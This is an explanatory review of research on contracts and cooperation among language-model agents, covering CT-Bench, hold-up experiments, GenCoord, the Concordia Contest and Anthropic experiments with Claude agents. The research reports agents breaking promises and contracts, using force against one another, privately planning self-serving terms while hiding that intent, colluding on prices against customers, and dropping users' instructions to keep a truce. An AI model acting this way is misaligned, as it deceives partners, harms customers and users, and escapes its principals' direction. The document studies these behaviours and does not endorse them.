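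In a chip contract, the players agree which squares each will provide chips for. The judge turns their conversation into a list in a standard data format. Each entry names the square, the giver, the receiver and the colour of the chip. Both players see the list and must accept it. From then on, a program transfers the chip whenever the receiver enters a listed square. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero for the whole game. On the board above, the list would contain B1, C3, A3 and C4. Red could no longer refuse to give the chip for C4, so both players would score 70.

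A natural-language contract begins with the same kind of negotiation, but the judge doesn't write a list. Instead, whenever a player wants to move, the judge rereads the whole conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the partner supplies the chip. Otherwise, the moving player has to use their own.

In a points contract, each player offers the other between 0 and 20 points, to be paid if the one offering reaches the goal. The judge summarises the terms, both players accept them, and a program transfers the points at the end. The players still depend on unenforced promises for chips, but the contract can make those promises worth keeping. Suppose Red and Blue each offer 10 points. If Red pays for C4, both finish, the two payments cancel out and Red scores 70. If Red refuses, it scores 75 but gives Blue 10 points and gets none back, so it ends with 65.

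A chip contract is therefore a hard device, since it takes away the option of refusing, while a points contract is a soft one.

### Which contracts helped?

The table shows how often both players finished when each model played against a copy of itself. All rows except the last are for Pay-for-Partner.

| Model | No contract | Points contract | Natural-language contract | Chip contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
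| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 46% | 55% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama Maverick | 95% | 99% | 62% | 94% |
| Llama Scout | 71% | 70% | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 44% | 49% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 28% | 29% | 68% |
| Average | 60% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
| Average with ordinary trading | 65% | 66% | 53% | 71% |

Chip contracts raised the average by 19 percentage points, but nearly all of the gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. Llama Maverick almost always succeeded with promises alone, so an agent can do well in CT-Bench without a commitment device if its partner keeps its promises. Maverick's success may have come partly from generosity. In ordinary trading, both Llama models often proposed or accepted swaps that didn't benefit them, despite the instruction to be selfish.

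Chip contracts helped less with ordinary trading, where nobody can go back on a swap. On the mutually dependent boards, pairs that could swap chips earned 93% of the highest possible total without any contract. All of these models were well behind the leading ones by late 2026. All except GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each kind of contract, so differences of a few points mean little.

Games between different models give the clearest evidence that chip contracts removed the temptation to break promises. On mutually dependent boards without contracts, Qwen-3-30B moved first and broke 96 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 34 of its 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With chip contracts, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5.

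Points contracts left GPT-4.1 at 3.9. When Qwen-3-30B played against itself, it signed nearly every points contract and still broke 86% of its promises. The payments may have been too small, or the model may have ignored them when deciding whether to give up a chip. Unlike a hard device, a soft one works only if the agent takes the changed payoffs into account.

### Missing squares and lopsided deals

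Many contracts were incomplete. On mutually dependent boards, the two players need four chips from each other, but the contracts covered an average of only about 2.6 moves per game. Players with chip contracts often arranged the rest through further promises, and both finished in 79% of games. Players with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further arrangements, and both finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract. When players with natural-language contracts declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with chip contracts.

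*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* concludes that natural-language contracts made the models rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. However, the comparison changes both the type of contract and how players reviewed it. Players with a chip contract saw a list of the covered squares and had to confirm it, which made gaps easier to notice, while players with a natural-language contract had only the conversation. An experimenter could separate the effects by having the judge write a plain-English summary for both players to confirm.

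The judge's interpretation seems to have caused few problems. The researchers found that it should have rejected three of the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts. In each case, it had confused a square with a nearby one. This check could not reveal moves that the judge wrongly rejected.

The players themselves misread the board more often in a sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1. Red first offered a red chip for a blue square. Blue pointed out the mistake but then made two of its own, asking for a red chip to enter the green goal and overlooking a red square on its route. Red's next offer repeated both. Blue noticed them only when it traced its route square by square, and the final contract corrected them. Blue had also claimed that it could finish without help, which was impossible on that board. Red believed this and added a green chip to its offer.

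Other deals heavily favoured one player. On one asymmetric board, Blue needed a single red chip. Red demanded 20 points, Blue offered 5, and Red came down to 18. Blue then asked for 15, but said in the same message that it would accept 18, so Red stayed at 18. With this deal, Red would score 83 and Blue 57 if both took the shortest route. Without a deal, Red would have scored 70 and Blue nothing, so both were better off with it.

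Chip contracts tended to have the opposite problem. On asymmetric boards, about half of them had each player pay for the same number of squares, although only Blue needed help. Blue's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. A selfish Red has little reason to sign such a contract. Both players did better than they could have alone on only 6% of asymmetric boards with chip contracts and 10% with points contracts. This never happened in Pay-for-Partner without contracts.

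Negotiating a favorable contract also takes understanding. When two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated points contracts on asymmetric boards, Red secured a net 12.9 points if the players could see each other's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 if they couldn't. Players in CT-Bench are told to negotiate a contract, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would think of one on its own, as some Claude agents with conflicting orders have done.

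### Newer models and the temptation to stop paying

Economists call the difficulty in CT-Bench the hold-up problem, in which one party gives something up first and the other can then refuse to give anything in return. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on a simpler version. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants it. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer just $1,000, and the seller does better to accept than to get nothing.

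Suppose the buyer instead has an option to buy at $15,000 and cannot get the product any other way. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so adapting earns the seller $7,000. But if the buyer may let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can offer $1,000 as before, leaving the seller unprotected.

Accordingly, the models playing sellers adapted the product in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 288 games in which the buyer could make a new offer. In an earlier experiment with people, sellers invested in 67% of pairs under the weaker option and in 42% without a contract.

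Yao and colleagues also checked whether the models had simply learned that options protect investments. They changed the prices so that the buyer would use the option even if the seller did nothing. No seller then adapted the product, so these models could tell a contract that removed the temptation to cheat from one that only appeared to.

Such models also exploit contracts that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts that ran for 11 weeks. In some versions, ingredient prices varied, food spoiled and deliveries fell short. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but 15% of the deals left at least one side worse off than it would have been without one. The models did not add clauses to cover what should happen after a shortfall unless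 a prompt encouraged them to.

In a separate test, Sajja and colleagues gave the models ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept to the terms as long as they did. The models broke the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had received all the food. At that point the customer needs nothing more from the caterer, just as Red needs nothing more from Blue after crossing C3.

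The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. Prompts that forbade defection or described incentives such as repeated dealings reduced the rate of breaches to between 3% and 13%. The models could therefore comply more often than they did when told only to maximise their own gains.

### Commitments between teammates in GenCoord

Teammates with the same goal have no such temptation, but they may still need to know exactly what each will do. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of commitments for pairs of agents in the building game Minecraft. In one task, the first agent knows that the team has to make a crafting table, but only the second knows which of them should build it. If the second agent is the builder, the first should hand over wooden planks. Otherwise, the first should build the table and hand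 it over.

A GenCoord proposal lists the steps the sender will take and those it asks its partner to take. For example, the sender may propose to collect and deliver eight planks, and ask its partner to turn them into a table. If this doesn't fit what the partner knows, the partner can reject the proposal, which ends the exchange, or suggest an alternative for the sender to include in a revised proposal.

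A program then checks that the two sets of steps agree on the items, quantities and order. If they do, the proposal becomes a commitment. The sender must deliver the planks, and the receiver does not have to do the remaining work until a check of its inventory shows that they have arrived.

This replaces open-ended conversation, in which each model has to interpret the other's messages before acting. A complete request specifies the partner's steps, so a simple program can carry them out without calling the partner's language model again.

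Commitments mainly saved time. With small models trained for the purpose, agents succeeded in all 128 test tasks whether they used commitments or conversation, but commitments cut the median time to reach an agreement from 7.1 to 2.3 seconds and the amount of data exchanged by 93%. The time saving came from brevity, because the models took about as long as they did with conversation when they wrote the same information in a wordier structured format. With a larger DeepSeek model, nearly all tasks succeeded either way, and commitments reduced the average time by 30%.

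Agents also did better when they committed to several steps at once instead of one. Their success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 91.3% to 98.1%, and they made about a third fewer decisions.

Communication is crucial in these tasks. If two equally likely assignments look the same to an agent but require different actions, the agent can choose correctly only half the time on average without its partner's information. Binding commitments are not crucial, because neither agent gains anything by keeping the planks. Commitments in GenCoord make a teammate predictable, and the agents would have the same reason to keep them if nobody checked. But in CT-Bench, Red would be tempted to keep its last chip if nobody enforced the contract.

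Keeping a commitment also doesn't guarantee that it was the right one. In one test, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave the sender the wrong answer about who should build the table. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled every one, but none of the 480 trials met the original requirements.

Chip contracts in CT-Bench may help both by stopping a player from refusing to hand over chips and by giving both players an agreed plan. Points contracts can remove the temptation to refuse without providing a plan, and they hardly raised the number of games in which both players finished. This suggests that the plan helped chip contracts succeed, although the points contracts may also have been badly designed. An experimenter could measure the plan's contribution by giving both players the same list of squares without enforcing it. Any improvement over games without a contract would come from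 better coordination, and any further improvement once the list became binding would come from commitment.

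## Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia Contest

Players in CT-Bench know the rules before they start and always play on the same kind of board. A general-purpose agent has to deal with strangers in situations its designers did not foresee. The Concordia Contest of 2024 tested language-model agents in five kinds of social situation, each calling for a different mix of understanding, communication and commitment. Entrants could practise on public examples of all five, but did not know the exact scenarios or partners that would be used in the final evaluation.

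### Melting Pot and the idea of a background population

The contest's method comes from Melting Pot, a test suite for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical part of a game, called the substrate, from the agents in it. The substrate includes the map, the objects and the rules. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population, which consists of agents that the designers have trained or programmed.

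In Melting Pot, agents may train in a substrate for as long as their designers like, but they meet the background population only in the test. The test therefore shows whether they can cope with new partners in a familiar place. Designers can also make a new test by putting a new population into an existing game, which is faster than building a new game. Melting Pot began with 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

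Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has two main modes. In resident mode, the agents being tested outnumber the background players, and in visitor mode the background players outnumber them. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everybody behaved as it does.

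Leibo and colleagues found a weakness that appeared only when agents played with strangers. They trained three kinds of agent, rewarding them either for their own results or for the group's average. In the Stag Hunt, two of the three kinds did about equally well with their training partners under either reward. With strangers, the agents trained on the group's reward scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors took advantage of them. But in Cleanup, the game about apples and a dirty river, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play.

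### How the best entries in an earlier contest avoided cooperating

A contest based on Melting Pot showed that strangers alone do not make a suite a good test of cooperation. Its organisers labelled each of 51 held-out scenarios with the cooperative abilities that it demanded, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used these labels to estimate what each entry was good at. Their model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each of seven abilities:

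score = *x*<sub>1</sub> · *x*<sub>2</sub> · … · *x*<sub>7</sub>

If the scenario demands ability *j*, *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the entry's strength in that ability. Otherwise, *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the entry's base chance, which measures how well it does when nobody needs to cooperate.

Suppose one entry has a base chance of 0.95 and a strength of 0.6 in every ability, while another has 0.85 and 0.8. In a scenario that requires none of the abilities, the first scores about 0.70 and the second 0.32. In a scenario that requires three, the first scores 0.18 and the second 0.27. If the scenarios are split evenly between these two kinds, the first entry wins easily, even though the second is better at cooperating.

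Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern among the real entries. High-scoring entries had high base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner had reportedly used hand-written rules for each substrate. The estimates are rough, because only a few scenarios required certain abilities, and the researchers left out labels that were not associated with lower scores.

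### A language model as game master

Melting Pot agents move around a grid and cannot talk. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, which replaces the grid with a story. The idea comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes the world and decides what happens when players try to do something.

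In Concordia, the game master is a program built around a language model. At each step it sends every agent a description of what that agent can observe. The agent replies in ordinary English with the action it will attempt, and the game master determines whether the attempt succeeds and describes what happened. If two agents attempt incompatible actions, the game master resolves the conflict. It also records whatever matters to the experiment. For example, if an agent with 12 coins tries to pay 15 for a basket of apples, a game master that tracks money can reject the payment.

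An agent is also a language model surrounded by ordinary code, which stores the agent's memories and selects the relevant ones before each decision. In the basic design, the model answers three questions in turn: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what a person like that would do in this kind of situation.

The contest organisers supplied the model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and limited how often an agent could call it at each step. Entrants wrote only the code around it. This stopped rich teams from winning with a better model, and differences between entries therefore come from their code.

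### Cooperative intelligence as finding mutual gains

The contest's organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, not just success in one game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the ability to find and realise mutual gains across many settings and with many partners. The definition builds on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It adds a wide range of partners and counts only goals that represent mutual gains.

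To measure this, the organisers needed settings in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. Before anyone entered the contest, they designed five such settings and labelled each with the abilities they expected it to require.

| Setting | Situation | Organisers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs choose where to meet | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
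| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Labour action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or work | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Reality show | Contestants talk and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |

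Pub coordination mainly demands understanding and communication. An agent has to learn who prefers which pub and who is likely to follow whom. A pub may also close unexpectedly, and agents who know about the closure have to tell the others. Commitment matters little as long as agents value company more than their favourite pub, because nobody then wants to abandon the plan and go elsewhere alone.

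In haggling, a merchant has to understand what the other merchant will accept and do some arithmetic. The deal ends the negotiation, so neither merchant has a promise to keep afterwards. State formation is harder because the village elders must reach an agreement with each other, then win the support of influential people at home and keep to what they agreed. An elder who understands the other village but not their own may sign an alliance that their villagers will not support.

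In labour action, a strike raises every worker's wages only if enough workers join it, and a worker who stays at work keeps earning in the meantime. Workers therefore need some reason to believe each other's promises to strike. The reality show also requires an agent to recognise which game it is playing, because a promise that is enough in the Stag Hunt gives little assurance by itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

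None of the labels refers directly to commitment. The closest is "discouraging antisocial behaviour", which the organisers define as recognising uncooperative acts and imposing suitable sanctions. An agent that does this helps to enforce a norm, which gives others a reason to keep their word.

### What a visitor can reveal

The contest used Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. Suppose five friends choose between two pubs, the Anchor and the Bell, and each friend's score is the share of the other four who are in the same pub. Members of the background population always announce that they are going to the Bell, and go there. One entrant always goes to the Anchor. Another goes to the pub that most of the others have announced, and picks at random if nobody has said anything.

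| Entrant | Resident: four copies and one regular | Visitor: one copy and four regulars |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the Anchor | 0.75 | 0 |
| Follows the others | 1 | 1 |

In resident mode, the stubborn agent does fairly well because its copies share its habit. Its visitor score shows that it cannot adopt other agents' habits. Earlier work on Overcooked and Hanabi found the same weakness among agents with a common interest.

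Visitor mode can hide a different weakness, which is that followers can join a convention but not start one. If the one background player in resident mode also waits for somebody else to name a pub, the followers all choose at random and meet half of the others on average. They then score 0.5, compared with 1 as visitors.

Copies may also cooperate for reasons that would not extend to strangers. Two entrants, Sherlock and Secret AIgent, tried to detect copies of themselves and cooperate with them, but finished 23rd and 20th among the 25 entries and one baseline agent in the first ranking. A language model might favour its copies even without such code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that higher similarity scores generally made models more cooperative. In one version of its prompt, both agents were told how closely their answers to a named benchmark had matched. Resident scores combine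 any such effect with the ability to deal with the remaining strangers.

A visitor can also score high without cooperating. Suppose a strike succeeds if three of five workers join, and the four background workers always strike. A visitor who keeps working earns its wages and also gets the raise. If only two background workers strike, the visitor's choice decides the outcome. Visitor mode therefore tests willingness to strike only when the background players haven't already settled the outcome.

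### From 25 entries to one winner

The organisers' background players followed familiar human patterns, such as naive generosity, stubbornness and cooperating only with those who cooperate. Entrants had two months to develop their agents and could test them on the public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 new scenarios that changed the time, the place and the number of players in the five settings. A few of these tested whether agents would avoid being exploited by partners that offered no opportunity to cooperate.

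The game master's account of events determined each agent's score, and another component based on a language model turned that account into a number. Scores from different scenarios are hard to compare, so the organisers ranked agents with the Elo system from chess. Elo assigns each agent a rating based on which agents it beats, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

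chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

where *d* is the difference. The five entries that led this ranking then played against each other and the baseline, an organisers' program called the rational agent.

| Agent | Elo with the organisers' partners | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| In2AI Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Taehun Cha's agent | 1564 | 1561 |
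| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

On the usual Elo scale, Megamind's early lead of 111 points over the baseline means that it would beat the baseline about 65% of the time. In the final, its Elo rating was the lowest, below even the baseline's. Three ranking methods based on voting put Megamind fourth and the baseline last, so its fall below the baseline may be an artefact of Elo. But all four methods gave the same top three in the final, which did not include Megamind.

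Megamind chose one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. The winning agent, written by a doctoral student at Korea University, instead told the model to look for common ground among the other agents while still considering its own expected profit. These strategies may explain the difference in results, but a final with six agents is too small to show that. The final does show that an agent's ranking can change when it faces a different set of unfamiliar agents.

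### Five agents clearly better than the baseline

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary, *Concordia Contest*, 15 entries beat the best baseline. The full analysis, published in December 2025, accounted for chance and each scenario's difficulty. It found that only five entries were clearly better than the rational agent, and most of the rest were either indistinguishable from it or clearly worse.

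Smith and colleagues also estimated how the scenario labels affected scores. The labels for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In their summary, agents had moderate success in negotiation and serious difficulty persuading others or enforcing norms.

The evidence for the separate abilities is weaker than this suggests, because the organisers assigned ability labels to whole settings. Every setting except haggling is labelled for persuasion, so a low persuasion score may only mean that haggling was easier than the rest. Only the reality show is labelled for convention following, so any other difficulty in that setting, such as working out which game is being played, would look like trouble with conventions. The negotiation label covers both haggling and state formation,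 which may explain how negotiation could lower scores even though some agents haggled fairly well.

The organisers then estimated each agent's abilities with the method Tešić and colleagues had used for Melting Pot. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates depend on the same labels. Varying one demand within a setting would give better evidence. For example, an experimenter could run the same strike with workers who have already decided to join and with workers who need convincing. A larger gap between two agents in the second version would suggest a difference in persuasion rather than in general ability.

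Other problems had little to do with cooperation. Agents lost sight of their goals, and Gemma sometimes produced text that made no sense in the scenario. Entrants reported that their agents often said one thing and did another. As in Diplomacy, a count of broken promises would not distinguish such lapses from deceit. Several entrants said their agents had scored much better during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that scores may have been low partly because entrants tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios.

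### What a 2024 contest can say about the models of 2026

Smith and colleagues report results only for Gemma 2, which was a small model even in 2024, so the average of 0.426 is a poor guide to what current models could do. Many of the failures in the contest came from losing track of a goal over a long task, and newer models are much better at keeping track of one. The ranking of entries might also change with a stronger model, because code that helps a weak model plan may not help a strong one.

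There is less reason to expect better models to be more cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on 38 games and found that models from different companies and generations became more alike in competitive play but not in cooperation. It tested the leading models only once in each condition, so its figures for individual models are imprecise. Tewolde and colleagues also found that recent models defect in one-shot dilemmas. A model that plans better might win the strike, or it might be better at letting others strike on its behalf.

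No rerun of the Concordia Contest with newer models appears to have been published, although later competitions test some of the same skills. *MindGames* (2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2025 in which agents had to infer hidden beliefs, predict opponents over repeated games, cooperate with partners who had different information, and deceive. In August 2026, IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026) invited entrants to build agents for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, with people among the players. Neither competition repeats Concordia's comparison between residents and visitors, so their results cannot show whether agents have improved on the 2024 scores.

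### Who decides what counts as cooperation?

In the contest's method, designers divide the possible strategies in each setting into cooperative and uncooperative ones. An agent's score is meant to depend on how many players end up cooperating. This avoids the difficult problem of deciding whether one player's gain outweighs another's loss.

In the strike scenario, the organisers count workers who strike together as cooperating and those who stay at work as defecting. This leaves out the boss, who is also a character. Higher wages come at the boss's expense, so the gains are mutual only among the workers. A worker who negotiated a compromise that suited everyone might have achieved more cooperation overall without being counted as cooperating.

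The organisers' definitions differ on whether the boss's losses count. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, the page that announced the competition, defines cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, so by that definition they should. The definition in the final paper requires only mutual gains among the agent and its partners. The two definitions agree in haggling, where a good deal benefits both merchants and nobody else is affected.

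Designers cannot avoid such choices, since every test needs some way to tell success from failure, but each choice would matter less if they reported several measures. For Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues proposed recording the background players' rewards separately, which would show when a visiting agent gains at those players' expense. They also suggested measuring how equally the background players share their rewards. Concordia could report the same measures for the boss, the villagers and anyone else whom the agents' decisions affect.

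The contest also depends on the claim that its settings reward only cooperation. The estimates for Melting Pot suggest that some winners there did well mainly where cooperation was unnecessary. Concordia's organisers made it harder to do well without cooperating by keeping the final scenarios secret, but an agent can still get a good price by haggling stubbornly with a partner who gives way.

### Can a language model be a fair referee?

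The game master's judgement affects every result in Concordia, whereas in a grid game a program determines whether an agent moves. If an agent writes that it secures the support of the whole village, the game master has to treat this as an attempt and let the villagers answer for themselves. If it accepts the sentence as fact, the agent has persuaded the game master instead of its partners. Smith and colleagues write that reproducing the contest requires access to no model other than Gemma, so the game master evidently had the same limitations as the players.

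*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) cites simulations in which agents talked plausibly while claiming to own things they did not have. It recommends a ledger, a conventional program that checks every transaction before it takes effect. Concordia allows this because its game master can combine fixed code with calls to a language model in any proportion, as Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*. Code can reliably track coins, votes and who went to which pub, but it cannot easily judge whether an insult has ended a friendship, so the most social parts of a scenario are the hardest to check.

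The component that scores the agents adds another judgement, and the organisers also used a language model for some of their analysis. One published excerpt shows how the model's analysis can mislead. In a haggling scenario, a merchant called Maeve says she paid two coins for each apple, then offers to sell them for one and a half, and later for one and a quarter. The model's summary praises her for balancing assertiveness with flexibility and for reaching a pragmatic agreement. If she really paid two coins, she lost money on every apple. She may have been bluffing about the cost, or Gemma may have made up the figure, but the summary mentions neither possibility.

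Partners run by language models may also be too easy to deal with. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and finds that the simulated ones did not become less willing to buy in cases where real customers did. A simulated merchant might likewise keep bargaining with a haggler whose behavior could annoy a person into refusing the sale. The contest's scripted strategies reduce this risk because a designer can tell a background player to be stubborn, but a language model still has to act out the script.

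Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had not agreed on when results from such simulations apply to real people, and called this the field's highest priority. The game master's reliability is easier to test. An experimenter could save the agents' attempted actions from one scenario and have several models resolve them. If the agents' ranking depended on which model was the game master, the original scores would partly measure how well each agent's wording suited Gemma. Repeating the comparison with a game master written mostly in code would show how much of this problem a ledger removes.

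## Claude agents with conflicting orders and with prices to set

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program, the first in Rust, the second in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The program ran on a single shared machine, so each agent's version got in the way of the others'.

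Each episode lasted up to four hours, and each model played 120 episodes. All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately hindering them, and they began to obstruct one another. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended: by force, when one agent stopped the others from continuing; by passivity, when all but one gave up; or by truce, when all three agreed on a way to end it. The remaining conflicts were still unsettled when time ran out.

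Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. In most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. The 98% includes some episodes in which a Mythos 5 agent first stopped the others by force, then reversed this and made peace, so it is a poor measure of how peaceful the conflicts were. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

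The agents also met only copies of themselves. A proposal that appeals to one copy will probably appeal to the others, so truces may be easier to reach than among different models. An experimenter could check this by putting one Mythos 5 agent with two Opus 4.6 agents. The researchers based the conflict on something they had seen in real use, but they created it deliberately, so the results don't show how often such conflicts happen outside the laboratory.

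### How a conflict became a contest

An agent whose work keeps getting reversed may be facing an enemy or a colleague with different orders. Resisting makes sense against an enemy, but a colleague following orders will try again. The agents that made peace had recognised that the others were following instructions too. This took understanding, because nobody had told them what the others' instructions were.

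They also had to find a way to say so, and left messages in text files and in the notes that accompany changes to software. They explained the conflict, apologised and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly. An apology doesn't bind an agent to anything, but these agents also removed the programs they had used against each other, which gave the others better evidence that they meant it.

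In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents then agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language. The winner would take over the project and the losers would stand down.

An agent might accept such a contest even on poor terms, because a small chance of winning is better than an endless conflict. Suppose getting its own language into use is worth 1 to each agent, and an endless conflict is worth 0 to all of them. A contest that each is equally likely to win is worth about 0.33 to each. If Rust has an 80% chance of winning and the others 10% each, the contest is still worth 0.1 to each of the agents for Go and TypeScript. The Rust agent can therefore push for measures that suit Rust, as long as the others don't feel cheated and reject the contest.

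One Rust agent reasoned similarly. It expected to win, described its proposal in its private reasoning as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that favoured it. Its ability to predict what the others would accept helped end the conflict and gave it an advantage.

Anthropic calls the contest a "self-negotiated commitment device", but it was a weak one. Under the payoffs above, a loser gets 0 if it stands down and 0 if it restarts the conflict and neither side ever wins, so it does better to break its word if it has any chance of winning by force. The public result made a breach obvious but did not penalize it. The losers stood down anyway, so their willingness to accept a fair-looking result probably mattered more than the device.

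### Whose instructions did the losers give up?

The losing agents kept their word to each other by abandoning what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) concludes that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because two of the three users lost their requirement without having a say. A performance test may not have measured what those users cared about. Someone might want a program in Go because their staff know the language, even if the Rust version runs faster.

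Carrying out an order to the letter doesn't solve the problem either. In Anthropic's example, a person who asks an agent to buy shoes also wants the right size and a sensible price, and a reasonable agent should know this without being told. Similarly, a user who wants a program in TypeScript presumably doesn't want it if it means a fight with two colleagues. But the agent doesn't know what the user would give up instead, so it has a good reason to stop and ask.

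*The Agents Called a Truce* proposes that the system halt when instructions conflict and return the choice to a person, and that someone other than the agents judge whether each task is complete. A coordinator with real control could also have picked one language before the work began.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, asks more broadly how readily an agent will drop its own task for one a group prefers. An agent that never does this may end up in pointless conflicts, but if an agent does it too easily, other agents can recruit it for purposes its user would reject. A truce rate rewards giving way without counting what the user loses, so an agent could score well by being too compliant.

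### Sellers who agreed not to compete

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents cooperated at their customers' expense. Between three and eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. The game is a version of Bertrand competition, a standard economic model in which buyers choose the cheapest seller.

In an example with three sellers, each item costs the seller 10, and 90 customers per round each buy one item from the cheapest seller, dividing evenly if sellers tie. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 items and earns a profit of 180. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 sells all 90 and earns 539.10. Undercutting is also profitable at any other shared price well above 10, so in a single round competition should push the price down to about 10 and leave almost no profit.

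Repeated play changes this, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that after any undercutting, all the sellers charge 10 for good. A seller among *n* can take the whole market's profit once, or keep its share of 1/*n* for as long as the game continues. If the chance of another round is δ, keeping to the high price is worthwhile when

1/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers can sustain the high price if δ is at least about 67%, but eight need at least 87.5%, because each has a smaller share to lose.

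When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, one pointed out in round 1 that they all paid the same wholesale price and that a price war would only hurt everyone's profits. It offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

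Anthropic also describes the matching prices as collusion, but competition drives sellers of the same product to the same price as well. Collusion and competition differ in how far the price stays above 10. Copies of one model may also choose the same price because they reason alike. In a different experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a software project the same name. Hiding the listings board would show whether the sellers were responding to each other or only reasoning alike.

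Agents built on different models can also agree on prices. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run businesses, has different models operate competing vending machines at one location in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. The trade publication Vending Times describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 managed machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. The models could propose and agree to a cartel but were less reliable at keeping to it, which benefited their customers.

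### Three ways cooperative skill can do harm

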